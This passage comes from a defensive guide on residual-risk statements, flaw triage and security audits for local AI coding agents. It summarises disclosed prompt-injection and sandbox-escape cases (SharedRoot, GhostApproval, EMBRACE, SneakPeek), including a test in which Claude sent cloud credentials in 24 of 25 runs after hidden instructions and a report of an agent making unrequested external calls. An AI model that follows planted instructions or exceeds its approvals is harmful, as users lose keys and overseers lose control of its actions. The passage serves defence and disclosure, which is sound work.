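| Supply user information (Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II) | Manufacturer | Intended purpose, security properties, circumstances that may create significant risk, secure use, reporting contact and end of support | 11 December 2027; older products only after a substantial modification |
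| Publish details of fixed vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | Affected product, impact, severity and remedy, once an update is available | 11 December 2027; older products only after a substantial modification |
| Compensate for defective products (Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturer and, in some cases, others in the supply chain | No set statement; a warning doesn't remove liability | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
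| Avoid deceptive claims (FTC Act, section 5) | Companies under the FTC's authority | No set statement; claims need a reasonable basis, and omissions must not mislead | Already in force |

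## Writing the residual-risk statement

A complete residual-risk statement usually needs facts from both the vendor and the deployer. The vendor can describe the product as it ships, but only the deployer knows what is on a particular machine, such as the production token in the example laptop's home folder.

Anthropic warns on its Claude Code security page (as of late November 2026) that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". This is true whether or not the developer on the example laptop turns on the sandbox, keeps the token in the home folder, or approves a particular command, so it doesn't help them make those choices. A useful statement would be specific enough to be false of some other product or settings.

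### What to include and where to put it

A usable statement has ten parts. Each helps a reader with a particular decision, which also suggests where to put it.

| Part | What the reader can decide | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version and date | Whether the statement applies to their copy | Everywhere |
| Default settings | What to change before the first task | Installation |
| Components each control covers | Which extensions need limits of their own | Short version at installation, full list in administrator documentation |
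| What enforces each control | Whether it still works when the model is misled | Administrator documentation |
| Behaviour on failure | Whether to leave the agent unattended | Installation, and on screen when the failure happens |
| Known weaknesses | What to keep out of the agent's reach | Beside the setting concerned |
| Measured error rates, with sample and test type | How far to rely on the model or reviewer | System card, with a link from the setting |
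| Risks out of scope | Which other controls to buy or build | Administrator documentation |
| Duties left to the user | Whether they can realistically carry them out | Installation, and beside the setting concerned |
| Recovery steps | What to do in the first hour | Administrator documentation, with a copy the user can open without the agent |

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what AI companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information might inform. They are writing about company reports, and both have ties to the Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations they discuss. The same questions apply to a residual-risk statement in a single dialog box. Somebody installing an agent wants to start work and will read a few lines, while an administrator choosing settings for 500 people needs the whole list of risks.

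The best moment to mention a risk is when the user is about to increase it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a page about Codex's cloud service, lists four risks directly above the instructions for turning on internet access, including prompt injection and the loss of code or secrets. OpenAI then advises allowing only the sites and request types that the task needs. For the local version of Codex, OpenAI's documentation puts an "Elevated Risk" label beside the network setting and the option that removes the sandbox.

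Vendors also put warnings in the names of settings, such as Codex's `danger-full-access` and Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anyone who types the name or finds it in a script sees the warning, even if they never open the documentation. But a name can't explain the danger. According to OpenAI's documentation of June 2026, full access also changes Codex's default web search from a stored index to live pages. A user who only wanted fewer prompts would also expose the agent to more text from strangers, so a line beside the setting should mention this.

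Administrators need to know which settings developers can still change. In June 2026, Anthropic explained that a company's central settings override a developer's on/off settings, but that the company's lists are merged with the developer's. The list of commands that run outside the sandbox has no central lock, so a developer can always add to it. An administrator who missed this might assure an auditor that every command runs in the sandbox. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six questions for an organisation adopting the product, including whether sandboxing is enforced or optional and who is accountable when an agent acts.

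A deployer can check a draft for gaps by giving it to a colleague and asking which of the threat model's routes they can find from it. This reveals omissions, but it can't show that the description is accurate. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) applies a similar test to its proposed bill of materials for agents, a structured list of an agent's parts and permissions. The test used 13 open-source agents and 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to examine whether the list contained the minimum information a reviewer would need to notice that a risk applied. For unsafe external actions, for example, the list must describe each tool's side effects and any approval step.

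### Wording in the Claude Code and Codex documentation

Anthropic's June 2026 note on credential files states that the sandbox's default "still allows reading credential files", gives the files' locations and names the setting that blocks access. Readers learn the default, the weakness and what they need to do in two sentences, and can check all three in a minute.

The note's placement is a bigger weakness than its wording. Users have to turn the sandbox on, and the set-up steps are at the top of Anthropic's page, but the note is much further down. Someone who followed the steps and stopped reading would have a working sandbox in which commands could still read their keys. In another section near the end, Anthropic mentions that sandboxed commands also inherit credentials stored in environment variables. Both facts would be more useful in the panel where the user turns on the sandbox.

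Anthropic's November page warns that "a Bash command you approve can still write anywhere your user account can" and that only a permission prompt enforces the workspace limit. The next entry recommends the sandbox for anyone who wants an operating-system limit. However, the passage describes Manual mode, and by then new terminal sessions started in auto mode. Readers using the default must infer that a command allowed by the automated reviewer can write just as widely if the sandbox is off.

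OpenAI's note on DNS rebinding is the most complete of the three. It covers the remaining gap, the complete fix, the user's own duty and the behaviour on failure, which is to block when a lookup fails. It gives no error rate, but one would add little, because the gap is in the design and an attacker either can or can't use it. Most developers wouldn't understand the note, which is acceptable in a section on network policy that administrators are likely to read.

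None of the three passages gives a version number, although a reader may be running a release from months earlier. OpenAI does better elsewhere on the same page, saying that Codex supported WSL1, an older Linux layer for Windows, through version 0.114 and dropped it in 0.115. Users can check their own version against that statement.

A residual-risk statement needs to describe failures precisely. According to Anthropic's November account of its sandbox runtime, the runtime starts with restrictive built-in limits if the default settings file is missing, but does not start if the file exists and is invalid. Describing both cases as "fails safely" would hide this difference.

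Vendors give less advice on recovery. OpenAI recommends committing work often so that users can undo changes in small steps, and Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended run. Neither practice helps with a stolen credential. Codex can export a detailed record of events for investigators, but the export is off by default, so somebody has to turn it on before an incident.

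An unverified post on Google's AI developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, shows what people need to know after an incident. The user had stopped the agent and begun replacing the exposed credentials. The user then asked whether Google had kept or transmitted the secrets that appeared in the logs, whether the agent should have behaved this way with approval mode on, and what else to do. A recovery section can answer all three questions in advance.

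### Known issues in Antigravity and OpenClaw's threat model

Google was unusually frank about Antigravity's security risks when it launched the product in November 2025. In the terms of use, it acknowledged "certain security limitations", including data theft and unauthorised code execution, according to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025). Willison (2025) noted that Google's page for bug reporters listed both as "known issues" when caused by prompt injection through the browser agent. Google was working on fixes.

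This disclosure is more informative than a statement that no system is immune, because it identifies the harm and one way it can happen. But users are less likely than security researchers to read a page about bug reports. Antigravity also showed a warning when the user opened a project, which is a good time to give one. Mindgard, an AI security company, objected that users had to accept the warning to reach any of the program's core functions. That requirement leaves users little to decide beyond whether to use the product.

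Useful details can also be published where few people will find them. According to a reply in the forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, Antigravity 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026, treats two more kinds of folder as sensitive, and in strict mode the agent must ask before opening them. The reply gives the version, date, setting and effect, but a forum thread mostly reaches people already confused by the change. The blogger DeepakNess quotes an older passage from Antigravity's documentation, which said the sandbox was off by default and available only on macOS. Unlike the forum reply, the quoted passage has no date or version, so readers can't tell whether it still applies.

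OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can direct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its community publishes a full threat model, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, currently version 1.0-draft. The document maps five trust boundaries, lists known gaps and names the urgent fixes that remain open. It also discloses that no sandbox separates an installed skill (a downloadable extension) from the agent's own privileges. This disclosure is especially useful because users can act on it by installing only skills they would trust with everything the agent can reach.

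The ratings are less useful because no test results support them. For example, OpenClaw rates VirusTotal malware scanning as "High when enabled" without giving a detection rate. The risk table also rates one threat as a critical risk and another as a high risk, although both have medium likelihood and critical impact. It covers only 13 of the catalogue's 22 threats. With numbers or a stated rule, a reader could tell whether these were errors or deliberate judgements. OpenClaw also lists the reports that fall outside its vulnerability scope in a separate file, so a user has to read both files.

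### How common disclosure is

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), is the best survey of individual products. They chose 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates and searched public material up to 31 December 2025 for 45 pieces of information about each. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments for only four agents.

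The gaps were largest for safety. The researchers checked eight safety fields per agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and nothing about outside testing for 23. They found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card, so Codex and Claude Code may be borderline cases.

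Many companies publish tests of the model but little about the product built around it. Staufer points out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that behaviour critical to safety also depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. For a local agent, a test of the model alone omits the permission rules and the sandbox, which provide much of the protection.

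These figures don't apply directly to local agents. Only four of the 30 products worked through file edits and terminal commands, while 13 were business workflow platforms, which had the most missing safety information. The researchers also excluded tools that only write code. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, which suggests that developers of the leading local agents disclose more than average. But a filled field means only that the researchers found some information, which a user may not be able to act on.

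eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes a newer survey that grades companies instead of products. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and gave none more than a C+. The grades cover areas such as governance and existential safety, so readers can't tell from them whether a company documents its sandbox well.

### A statement for the example laptop

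This statement assumes the developer uses the virtual machine, with auto mode for routine commands. The laptop details are invented, but the test results and product behaviour come from the Anthropic material discussed earlier.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product, version and date | Claude Code 2.1.285 with Claude Opus 5, in a Linux virtual machine on one developer's Mac. Checked on 30 November 2026. Check again after any update. |
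| Settings | Auto mode. Sandbox on (the vendor's default is off), retries outside it disabled. The agent must ask before posting to the issue tracker. |
| Coverage | The virtual machine and firewall limit everything the agent runs, including the hook and MCP servers. The sandbox limits shell commands only. The automated reviewer checks most actions but normally skips file edits in the workspace. |
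| Enforcement | The virtual machine software, the firewall and the Linux kernel enforce fixed limits. The reviewer is a model and can be wrong. |
| On failure | If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code exits. If the reviewer gives no verdict, the action doesn't run. Nobody has tested what happens if the firewall stops. |
| Known weaknesses | The agent can read the whole private repository and holds a tracker token. Outsiders can read some tickets. The agent can delete work that the developer hasn't fetched. |
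| Error rates | Prompt injection: 0 successes in 720 runs of 72 scenarios, in a test the vendor commissioned on version 2.1.205 in July 2026. The true rate for similar attacks could be as high as 4%. Overreach: the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in the vendor's own test in March 2026. Nobody has measured either rate on this machine. |
| Estimated loss | At a 4% success rate, and guessing that 1 document in 10,000 is hostile, there is about a 4% chance a year of losing roughly $50,000. This excludes mistakes and overreach. |
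| Out of scope | Flaws in macOS or the virtual machine software (IT department). Data that Anthropic holds (company's contract). Faults that pass code review (reviewer). |
| Duties | Developer: review each commit before pushing it, run unreviewed tests only in the virtual machine, and never copy the SSH key or cloud token into it. Team lead: approve each new site on the firewall's list. |
| Recovery | Pause the virtual machine and save a copy. From another device, revoke the tracker token and the Claude login. Call the security contact. Restore code from the Git host and rebuild the machine. Nobody can recall data that has already left. |

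The developer can read this in a few minutes. It admits that nobody has tested what happens if the firewall fails, and that the error rates come from other versions and other machines. A company might prefer to leave these admissions out, but without them a reader would give the figures too much weight. The first gap is also easy to fix, since someone can stop the firewall and see whether the agent can still reach the internet.

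The loss estimate depends heavily on a guess, but including it lets the team lead disagree with a specific number. If the company has already found hostile reports among its public bug reports, the team lead can raise the share of hostile documents and see how the estimate changes.

### Making a claim testable

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or falsify. She is writing about humans losing control of AI, which is much harder to measure than a local agent's access to files and the network, so vague claims about that access are less excusable. In this table, the weak sentence about good practices comes from Anthropic's security page, and the other two weak sentences are invented.

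| Weak sentence | Rewritten | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent runs in a secure sandbox." | With Claude Code 2.1.285's sandbox on, retries disabled and no extra folders allowed, a shell command can't create a file in the Documents folder, but it can read one there. | Put a harmless file in that folder. Ask the agent to read it with a shell command, then to create another beside it. |
| "Auto mode blocks dangerous actions." | In March 2026, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless ones. | Run the current version on the same cases and compare the results. |
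| "Always maintain good security practices." | Before starting the agent, make sure that it can't read any credential that gives access to production. | List the credentials its account can read, and ask the owner of each system what they open. |

The rewritten sentences are longer and make the product sound worse, which may be why vendors avoid them. Any user can test the sandbox claim, but only someone with access to Anthropic's test cases can rerun the auto mode test. A vendor that publishes a figure from such a test should therefore release the cases or let an outside assessor use them.

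### Does detail help attackers?

A precise statement gives an attacker useful information. The statement for the example laptop reveals that the agent holds a tracker token and that outsiders can read some tickets, which is a good starting point for stealing source code. The company should keep the statement internal.

The objection is much weaker for a vendor's public documentation. An attacker can install Claude Code or Codex and discover the default settings in an afternoon, while most users will never investigate them. Keeping quiet about readable credential files would therefore mainly disadvantage the files' owners. Saltzer and Schroeder argued more generally in 1975 that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works, a principle they called open design.

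Defenders also use published detail. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes how MITRE, an American research non-profit, mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and identified the techniques that attackers depend on most. Blocking one of these techniques can stop several kinds of attack. The benefit of publication is plausible but unproven, because the post doesn't measure whether publication reduced attacks or encouraged them.

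Disclosing a flaw that has no fix yet needs more care. Users may need a warning immediately so that they can turn off a feature, but they don't need instructions for exploiting the flaw. The vendor can name the affected versions, the boundary that failed, the possible harm and a workaround, and leave out the exploit method until most users have installed a fix. Skilled attackers may still work out the method from the workaround. That risk is usually worth accepting if the workaround protects users straight away, but not if few of them can apply it.

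### Do people read long warnings?

Many users won't read the residual-risk statement. The professional testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands shown to them, even though they had only a single prompt to read each time. If a vendor adds ten pages of warnings to the installation process, users will probably scroll past them.

This is a good reason to divide the statement up. At installation, the developer on the example laptop needs perhaps three lines: the sandbox is off, commands can read your keys, and here is how to change both. The DNS note can stay in the administrator documentation. Hossain and colleagues didn't test written statements, but their results with better-informed approval prompts offer some indirect support for putting facts where people make decisions.

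Changing a default is often more effective than improving a warning. If the sandbox blocked credential files from the start, the vendor would need to warn only the few users who chose to allow access. However, some tools would stop working until their users granted access, and vendors have reason to worry that frustrated users will switch off the whole sandbox. DeepakNess switched off Antigravity's sandbox after it repeatedly asked him to run the same repair command.

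Even if most users skip the statement, administrators use it to choose settings for everyone else, and assessors need it to know which claims to test. But nobody should count it as a control when estimating the remaining risk. If the example laptop is safe only when the developer remembers a sentence in the statement, the team should change the laptop's setup.

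## Deciding which reported flaws to fix and which risks to accept

A residual-risk statement can become wrong when a researcher reports a flaw it doesn't mention. The vendor then has to decide whether to fix the flaw or leave the risk with users, a process called triage. In 2026, vendors often made different decisions about reports of the same weakness, and Anthropic declined one report but accepted a similar one filed a day later.

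### A triage procedure

1. Reproduce the attack with the default settings and record the exact version. If it fails, try the version the researcher used before closing the report.
2. Name the promised limit that the attack crossed, and quote the public sentence that promises it.
3. Check whether the user knowingly allowed the action. This depends on what the screen showed, whether it was accurate, and whether it appeared before the action.
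4. Judge the reach (what an attacker gains) and the ease (what the attacker needs beforehand, and how much the user has to do).
5. Fix the flaw, mitigate it, document it or reject the report, and give the researcher the reason.

If an attack crosses a limit the vendor promised and the user didn't knowingly allow it, the vendor should fix the flaw. The attack's reach and ease determine how urgently. If a fix will take months, the vendor can reduce the danger in the meantime, for example by changing a default, and warn users. If an attack breaks no promise but would surprise a reasonable user, the vendor should change the documentation. Legal deadlines for reporting exploited flaws are separate from these decisions.

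It makes sense to reject a reported flaw when exploiting it gives the attacker nothing new. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Armadin, a security company, found that a program already running on a Windows computer could take full control inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the computer.

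This is a reasonable argument, since such a program can usually read the user's files without Cowork. But the attacker may gain a place to hide. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, acknowledges that security monitoring software on the computer can't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic could reject Armadin's report and still have good reason to warn administrators about this.

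A deployer can follow the same steps after a vendor declines a report, and then choose to change a setting, stop using the feature, or have a named person accept the risk.

### CVE identifiers, advisories and "informative"

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public reference number that lets vendors, researchers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. Many flaws also receive a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard system called CVSS.

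A security advisory is a notice that describes which users a flaw affects and what they should do. For example, GitLab's *GHSA-qmwg-qprg-3j38* (2026) covers a flaw in OpenClaw that allowed file reads through its browser features. It lists every version before 2026.4.9 as affected and gives upgrading as the fix, so users can quickly check whether their version is affected.

A company can't use CVEs alone to determine which flaws have fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports on four flaws that OX Security found in code editor extensions. Three received CVEs in February 2026, although their maintainers had not replied to OX and, according to OX, had not fixed them. The fourth has no CVE, but OX believes that Microsoft silently fixed it in September 2025. A company that tracked only CVEs would miss this flaw, even though it was the only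 one of the four that the company could patch.

A vendor that closes a report as "informative" generally found it useful but doesn't plan to treat the reported behaviour as a vulnerability. The behaviour may still be harmful, and it may later change. Users rarely find out about the status unless the researcher publishes the exchange.

### SharedRoot

Claude Cowork can run an agent's commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the virtual machine can access the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

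Accomplish AI, which found the SharedRoot flaw in Cowork, demonstrated that an agent could leave its virtual machine on a Mac and read and write files far outside the selected folder. According to The Hacker News, no permission prompt appeared. The agent could reach these files because Cowork shared the Mac's whole disk with the virtual machine and relied on restrictions inside the virtual machine to hide most of the files. Accomplish estimated that the flaw affected about 500,000 people but did not measure how often an attack would succeed.

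Under the triage procedure, this is a strong case for a fix. The attack crossed a limit that Anthropic had described publicly, without the user's approval. The agent could reach SSH keys and cloud credentials. An attacker also needs an exploitable flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel, which makes the attack harder, but Accomplish argues that new kernel flaws of this kind appear regularly. It recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, so that a kernel flaw would expose much less.

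Anthropic closed the report as informative without a dedicated fix. The newer version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which protects users who keep that setting, but those who run it locally are still exposed. The Hacker News calls the flaw "patched", which is misleading for local users. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* cites The Hacker News for its account of the closure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

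Anthropic handled another Cowork report differently. A researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Cowork's network limits allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service. Anthropic changed Cowork to accept only its own session's credentials for that traffic, then explained the failure publicly. Both flaws let data leave an area that Anthropic had described as contained. SharedRoot exposed more of the computer, but Anthropic responded to it only by changing a default.

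### GhostApproval

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, describes a flaw in six coding assistants. A malicious project could make an agent change a sensitive file outside the workspace, potentially giving an attacker lasting access to the computer. In some products, the approval prompt named a harmless project file instead of the file that would change. Other products made the change before asking for approval, or didn't ask at all.

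| Product | What went wrong with approval | Vendor's response | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered to undo | Accepted; CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Named the wrong file | Accepted; considering a CVE | Fixed on 22 May |
| Cursor | Named the wrong file | Accepted; CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed in version 3.0 |
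| Augment | Didn't ask | Acknowledged the report | No fix announced |
| Windsurf | Wrote before showing the choice | Acknowledged the report | No fix announced |
| Claude Code | Named the wrong file | Rejected; closed as "Informative" | Current versions show a warning |

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Wiz sells a product that detects this kind of attack, but the fixes from AWS, Google and Cursor support its findings. Amazon Q users had to check their version against two flaws, because version 1.65.0 avoided the project-configuration flaw that AWS disclosed, but Wiz lists every version before 1.69.0 as affected by GhostApproval.

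Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. This argument is weak when the approval prompt named the wrong file. In Wiz's test, Claude's reasoning identified the real file, but the prompt did not show it to the user.

It is also unclear when Anthropic addressed the problem. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that a warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 onwards have the warning. The early warning may not have covered every case, or may not have worked as intended. An advisory stating which versions warned about which cases would have helped users work out whether they were exposed.

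Anthropic's treatment of Claude Code also seems inconsistent with its advice about Cowork. It rejected a report of a weakness in Claude Code, but later treated a similar one as a design risk to prevent in Cowork. In its May account, it explained that software has to work out where a file path really leads before checking permission, because otherwise an agent could escape an authorised folder.

### EMBRACE

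In October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five AI coding tools, under the name EMBRACE. These browsers let an agent preview a web page it has built or read a page the user has open. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* explains that the vendors had loosened normal browser restrictions to allow this.

| Product | What an attacker's page could do | Vendor's response | Status at the end of October 2026 |
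|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Lead the agent to run a command after one keypress | No reply to the report of 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed before Forever reported it | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Codex | Read files across the disk after one click | No reply to the report of 27 July | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read files across the disk after one click | Declined, citing Workspace Trust | Not fixed |
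| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk after one click | Declined, citing Workspace Trust | A related flaw fixed; unclear whether the fix covers this one |

The Workspace Trust prompt asks whether the user trusts a project folder. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) found no relevant fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0, published on 28 and 29 October. It also noted that Cursor had not issued an advisory or a version number for its fix, so Cursor users can't easily tell whether they have it. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising these flaws.

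Microsoft had some reason to refuse, because a developer who trusts a project may run its build scripts, which can already read anything the developer can. But a developer who opens a report might reasonably expect the page to display information without searching the disk. The attack also bypassed a restriction that VS Code and Claude Desktop both used to try to keep local pages within the project folder. That both had such a restriction suggests that the vendors expected it to hold even in a trusted project.

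Anthropic's responses are harder to reconcile. It declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security, another security firm, filed on 24 July, although KIberblick describes the two reports as equivalent. Noma's report probably concerned SneakPeek, a flaw in the Claude desktop app's preview pane that let a malicious report file read credentials. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, Anthropic rated SneakPeek 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Its first fix was incomplete, and it released a fuller one in Claude Code Desktop 1.30096.1. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the correction to August.

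SneakPeek ran when Claude displayed the file, while Forever's attack needed the developer to click a link. That difference could justify a lower severity score for Forever's report, but it doesn't explain why folder trust would excuse one flaw and not the other, since the developer had chosen to open the malicious project in both scenarios. When a vendor accepts a report, it should search its recently closed reports for similar ones and reopen any whose closure contradicts the new decision.

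### Does trusting a folder mean accepting its risks?

Vendors have a good argument for giving the user some responsibility. The user knows where a project came from, while the harness may be unable to reliably distinguish malicious code from unusual code. Anthropic points out that developers regularly install packages from untrusted sources, which carries similar risks. If a vendor had to prevent every harm a trusted project could cause, it would be guaranteeing the safety of code it had never examined.

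The trust prompt also provides some protection. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that project files could run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. It treated these as flaws and changed Claude Code to wait for the user to accept the prompt before running such code.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the EMBRACE research, argues that the trust prompt doesn't give users a real choice. He told Help Net Security that refusing to trust a project makes the tool unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", and he concludes that the prompt gives users "zero protection". His objection applies well to Claude Code, where users must trust a folder before they can start a session, as Anthropic confirmed in its reply to Wiz. It applies less well to Codex, which ignores a project's own configuration until the user trusts the project. "Zero protection" is also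 too strong for Claude Code, because the prompt now stops project settings from running code before the user has had a chance to refuse.

Still, when almost everyone approves a prompt, an approval is weak evidence that the user considered the risk. Claude Code's users already approve nearly all its permission prompts, and they have even more reason to accept a folder-trust prompt if they can't work without accepting it.

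A user who gives an agent a harmful instruction has not necessarily accepted the risk. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to restrict network access and keep the credentials out of reach. It did not conclude that the employee had accepted the risk by supplying the prompt.

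How long consent lasts also matters. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack* (2026), a secondhand account of research by Immersive Labs, describes how a malicious change to a project could start a program on the computer of a developer who had already trusted the folder. Anthropic reportedly considered this the intended behaviour, because trusting a folder also covers content that arrives later, including other branches. A developer's decision to trust a folder in January could therefore count as approval of a program that a stranger added in August.

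A user's decision to trust a folder is a fair reason to decline a report if the prompt explained the danger and the user had a practical alternative. This justification is weak if the attack reached files the user had no reason to think were exposed, used code added after that decision, or relied on a false description in a later prompt.

### What a prompt must tell the user

Before a user trusts a folder, the prompt should explain:

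- which programs the project can start without asking again
- what those programs can read, change and contact, including anything outside the folder
- whether the decision also covers files that other people add later
- what the user can still do after refusing.

For a project that starts one local MCP server, the prompt could read: "This project will start a program called ticket-helper. It can read all your files, including passwords and keys, and connect to any website. We will ask again if the program or its settings change. If you refuse, you can still read and edit this project with the agent, but ticket-helper will not run."

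The vendor would have to make the last two sentences true. Prompting the user again after every edit would be tiresome, so the harness could do so only when a change affects something that can run automatically.

A prompt for a single action needs to name the file or service that the action will actually affect. Wiz recommends explicitly warning users when an action will affect a file outside the workspace, and waiting for permission before writing anything. An undo button is not a substitute for asking first, because an attacker may use the change before the user can reverse it.

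Accurate prompts make it fairer to hold users responsible, but even the best prompt Hossain and colleagues tested didn't stop every harmful approval. If the possible damage is severe, the vendor should also limit what an approved action can reach.

In discussing Cowork, Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge complicated shell commands, and that administrators should set a fixed limit when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception. By the same reasoning, an office worker's click on a folder-trust prompt is weak grounds for declining a report.

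### How accepted risks change the promise

Each time a vendor declines to fix a bypass of a security boundary, it narrows what it commits to enforcing, even if its documentation stays the same. One such decision may be reasonable, but after several, users may be relying on protections that the vendor no longer enforces.

To prevent this, the vendor can write down what each decision means for users and publish it with the affected versions. For some of these cases, the wording might be:

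| Decision | What users would need to know |
|---|---|
| Anthropic closed SharedRoot without a dedicated fix | If you run Cowork locally on a Mac, a flaw in its virtual machine could expose files outside the folder you selected. |
| Anthropic treated later branches as trusted | When you trust a folder, you also trust programs that other people add to it later. |
| Microsoft declined the EMBRACE report | If you open a page from a trusted project in VS Code's browser, it may be able to read files elsewhere on your computer. |

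A vendor that isn't willing to tell users they bear a risk should reconsider accepting that risk on their behalf. Administrators need the date of each decision so they can review their own settings.

Removing a feature also calls for an explanation. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes how a malicious browser extension could use Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work to the desktop app, to run code on the user's computer. Anthropic acknowledged the 14 May report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch, with a target of the end of October. On 4 November, Weizman wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until Dispatch was retired. He also claims that Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but has left the details for a later article. If he is right, users of those features will need a warning even after Dispatch is gone.

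Microsoft's decision requires a change in how the developer uses the example laptop. The developer keeps the production cloud token on the Mac and reviews the agent's commits there. If the developer opened a malicious test report from one of those commits in VS Code's built-in browser, the page could read the token, even though the agent's virtual machine can't. Until Microsoft fixes the flaw, the developer should open test reports from the agent's commits only inside the virtual machine. The team lead should add this duty to the residual-risk statement and check VS Code's release notes monthly to see whether it is still necessary.

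## Checking security claims against what is delivered

A vendor's claim about its product can become wrong even if its wording stays the same. The vendor may change a default, replace the model behind a feature or decline to fix a flaw, as Microsoft did with VS Code's built-in browser. An audit checks one claim at a time against the product as installed on a particular machine.

### An audit procedure

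1. Copy the claim word for word and save the page with its date.
2. Identify the control, the version, and whether the control is on by default.
3. Decide whether the claim is absolute (a thing can't happen) or comparative (one thing is safer than another).
4. Find out what somebody tested, who did the testing and who paid for it.
5. Test the installation.
6. Look for results from people the vendor didn't pay.
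7. Record one of four findings: the claim holds, it holds only under stated settings, nobody has tested it, or other evidence contradicts it.

Saving a copy matters because vendors revise their pages. On 8 August 2026, when Willison linked to Anthropic's announcement of the auto mode default, its title listed the Pro, Max and Team plans. A copy from after 22 October also lists Ultra. An older copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes auto mode as the starting mode on Pro, Max and Team plans only, while the November documentation removes this plan restriction from version 2.1.283 onward. David Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* counted 41 pages added to Anthropic's documentation index and 29 removed between late August and 12 November, when the index had 203. The handbook also warns against working from automated summaries, because one had reported three real features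 as non-existent.

A feature's name doesn't fully identify the security control, because the model behind it can change. In March 2026, Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, the classifier ran on Sonnet 5 in sessions that used Opus 5, according to *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026). When Wu and colleagues compared approval systems, they ran the official Claude Code 2.1.288 with Anthropic's rules and classifier prompt, but used a GPT-5.6 model as the classifier. Their result for auto mode therefore applies to a combination that Anthropic doesn't ship.

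The way a tester triggers an action can also affect the result. Anthropic doesn't release auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, tested it inside Claude Code by instructing the agent to propose each action. The study put this instruction in the system prompt. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. This fits the design, because the classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of permission. An auditor who types a destructive request is therefore testing whether auto mode obeys the user, and the result gives little evidence of whether it would stop the agent from going beyond what the user authorised.

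One counterexample refutes an absolute claim, but a comparative claim can be true despite many failures if the alternative fails more often. Checking a comparative claim therefore requires measuring how often both options fail on the same cases.

### Harmless checks of an installation

An auditor can test most local controls in an afternoon without attacking anything. The safest place to run the tests is a spare machine or a fresh copy of the virtual machine, with no real credentials on it.

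| Check | Expected result | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
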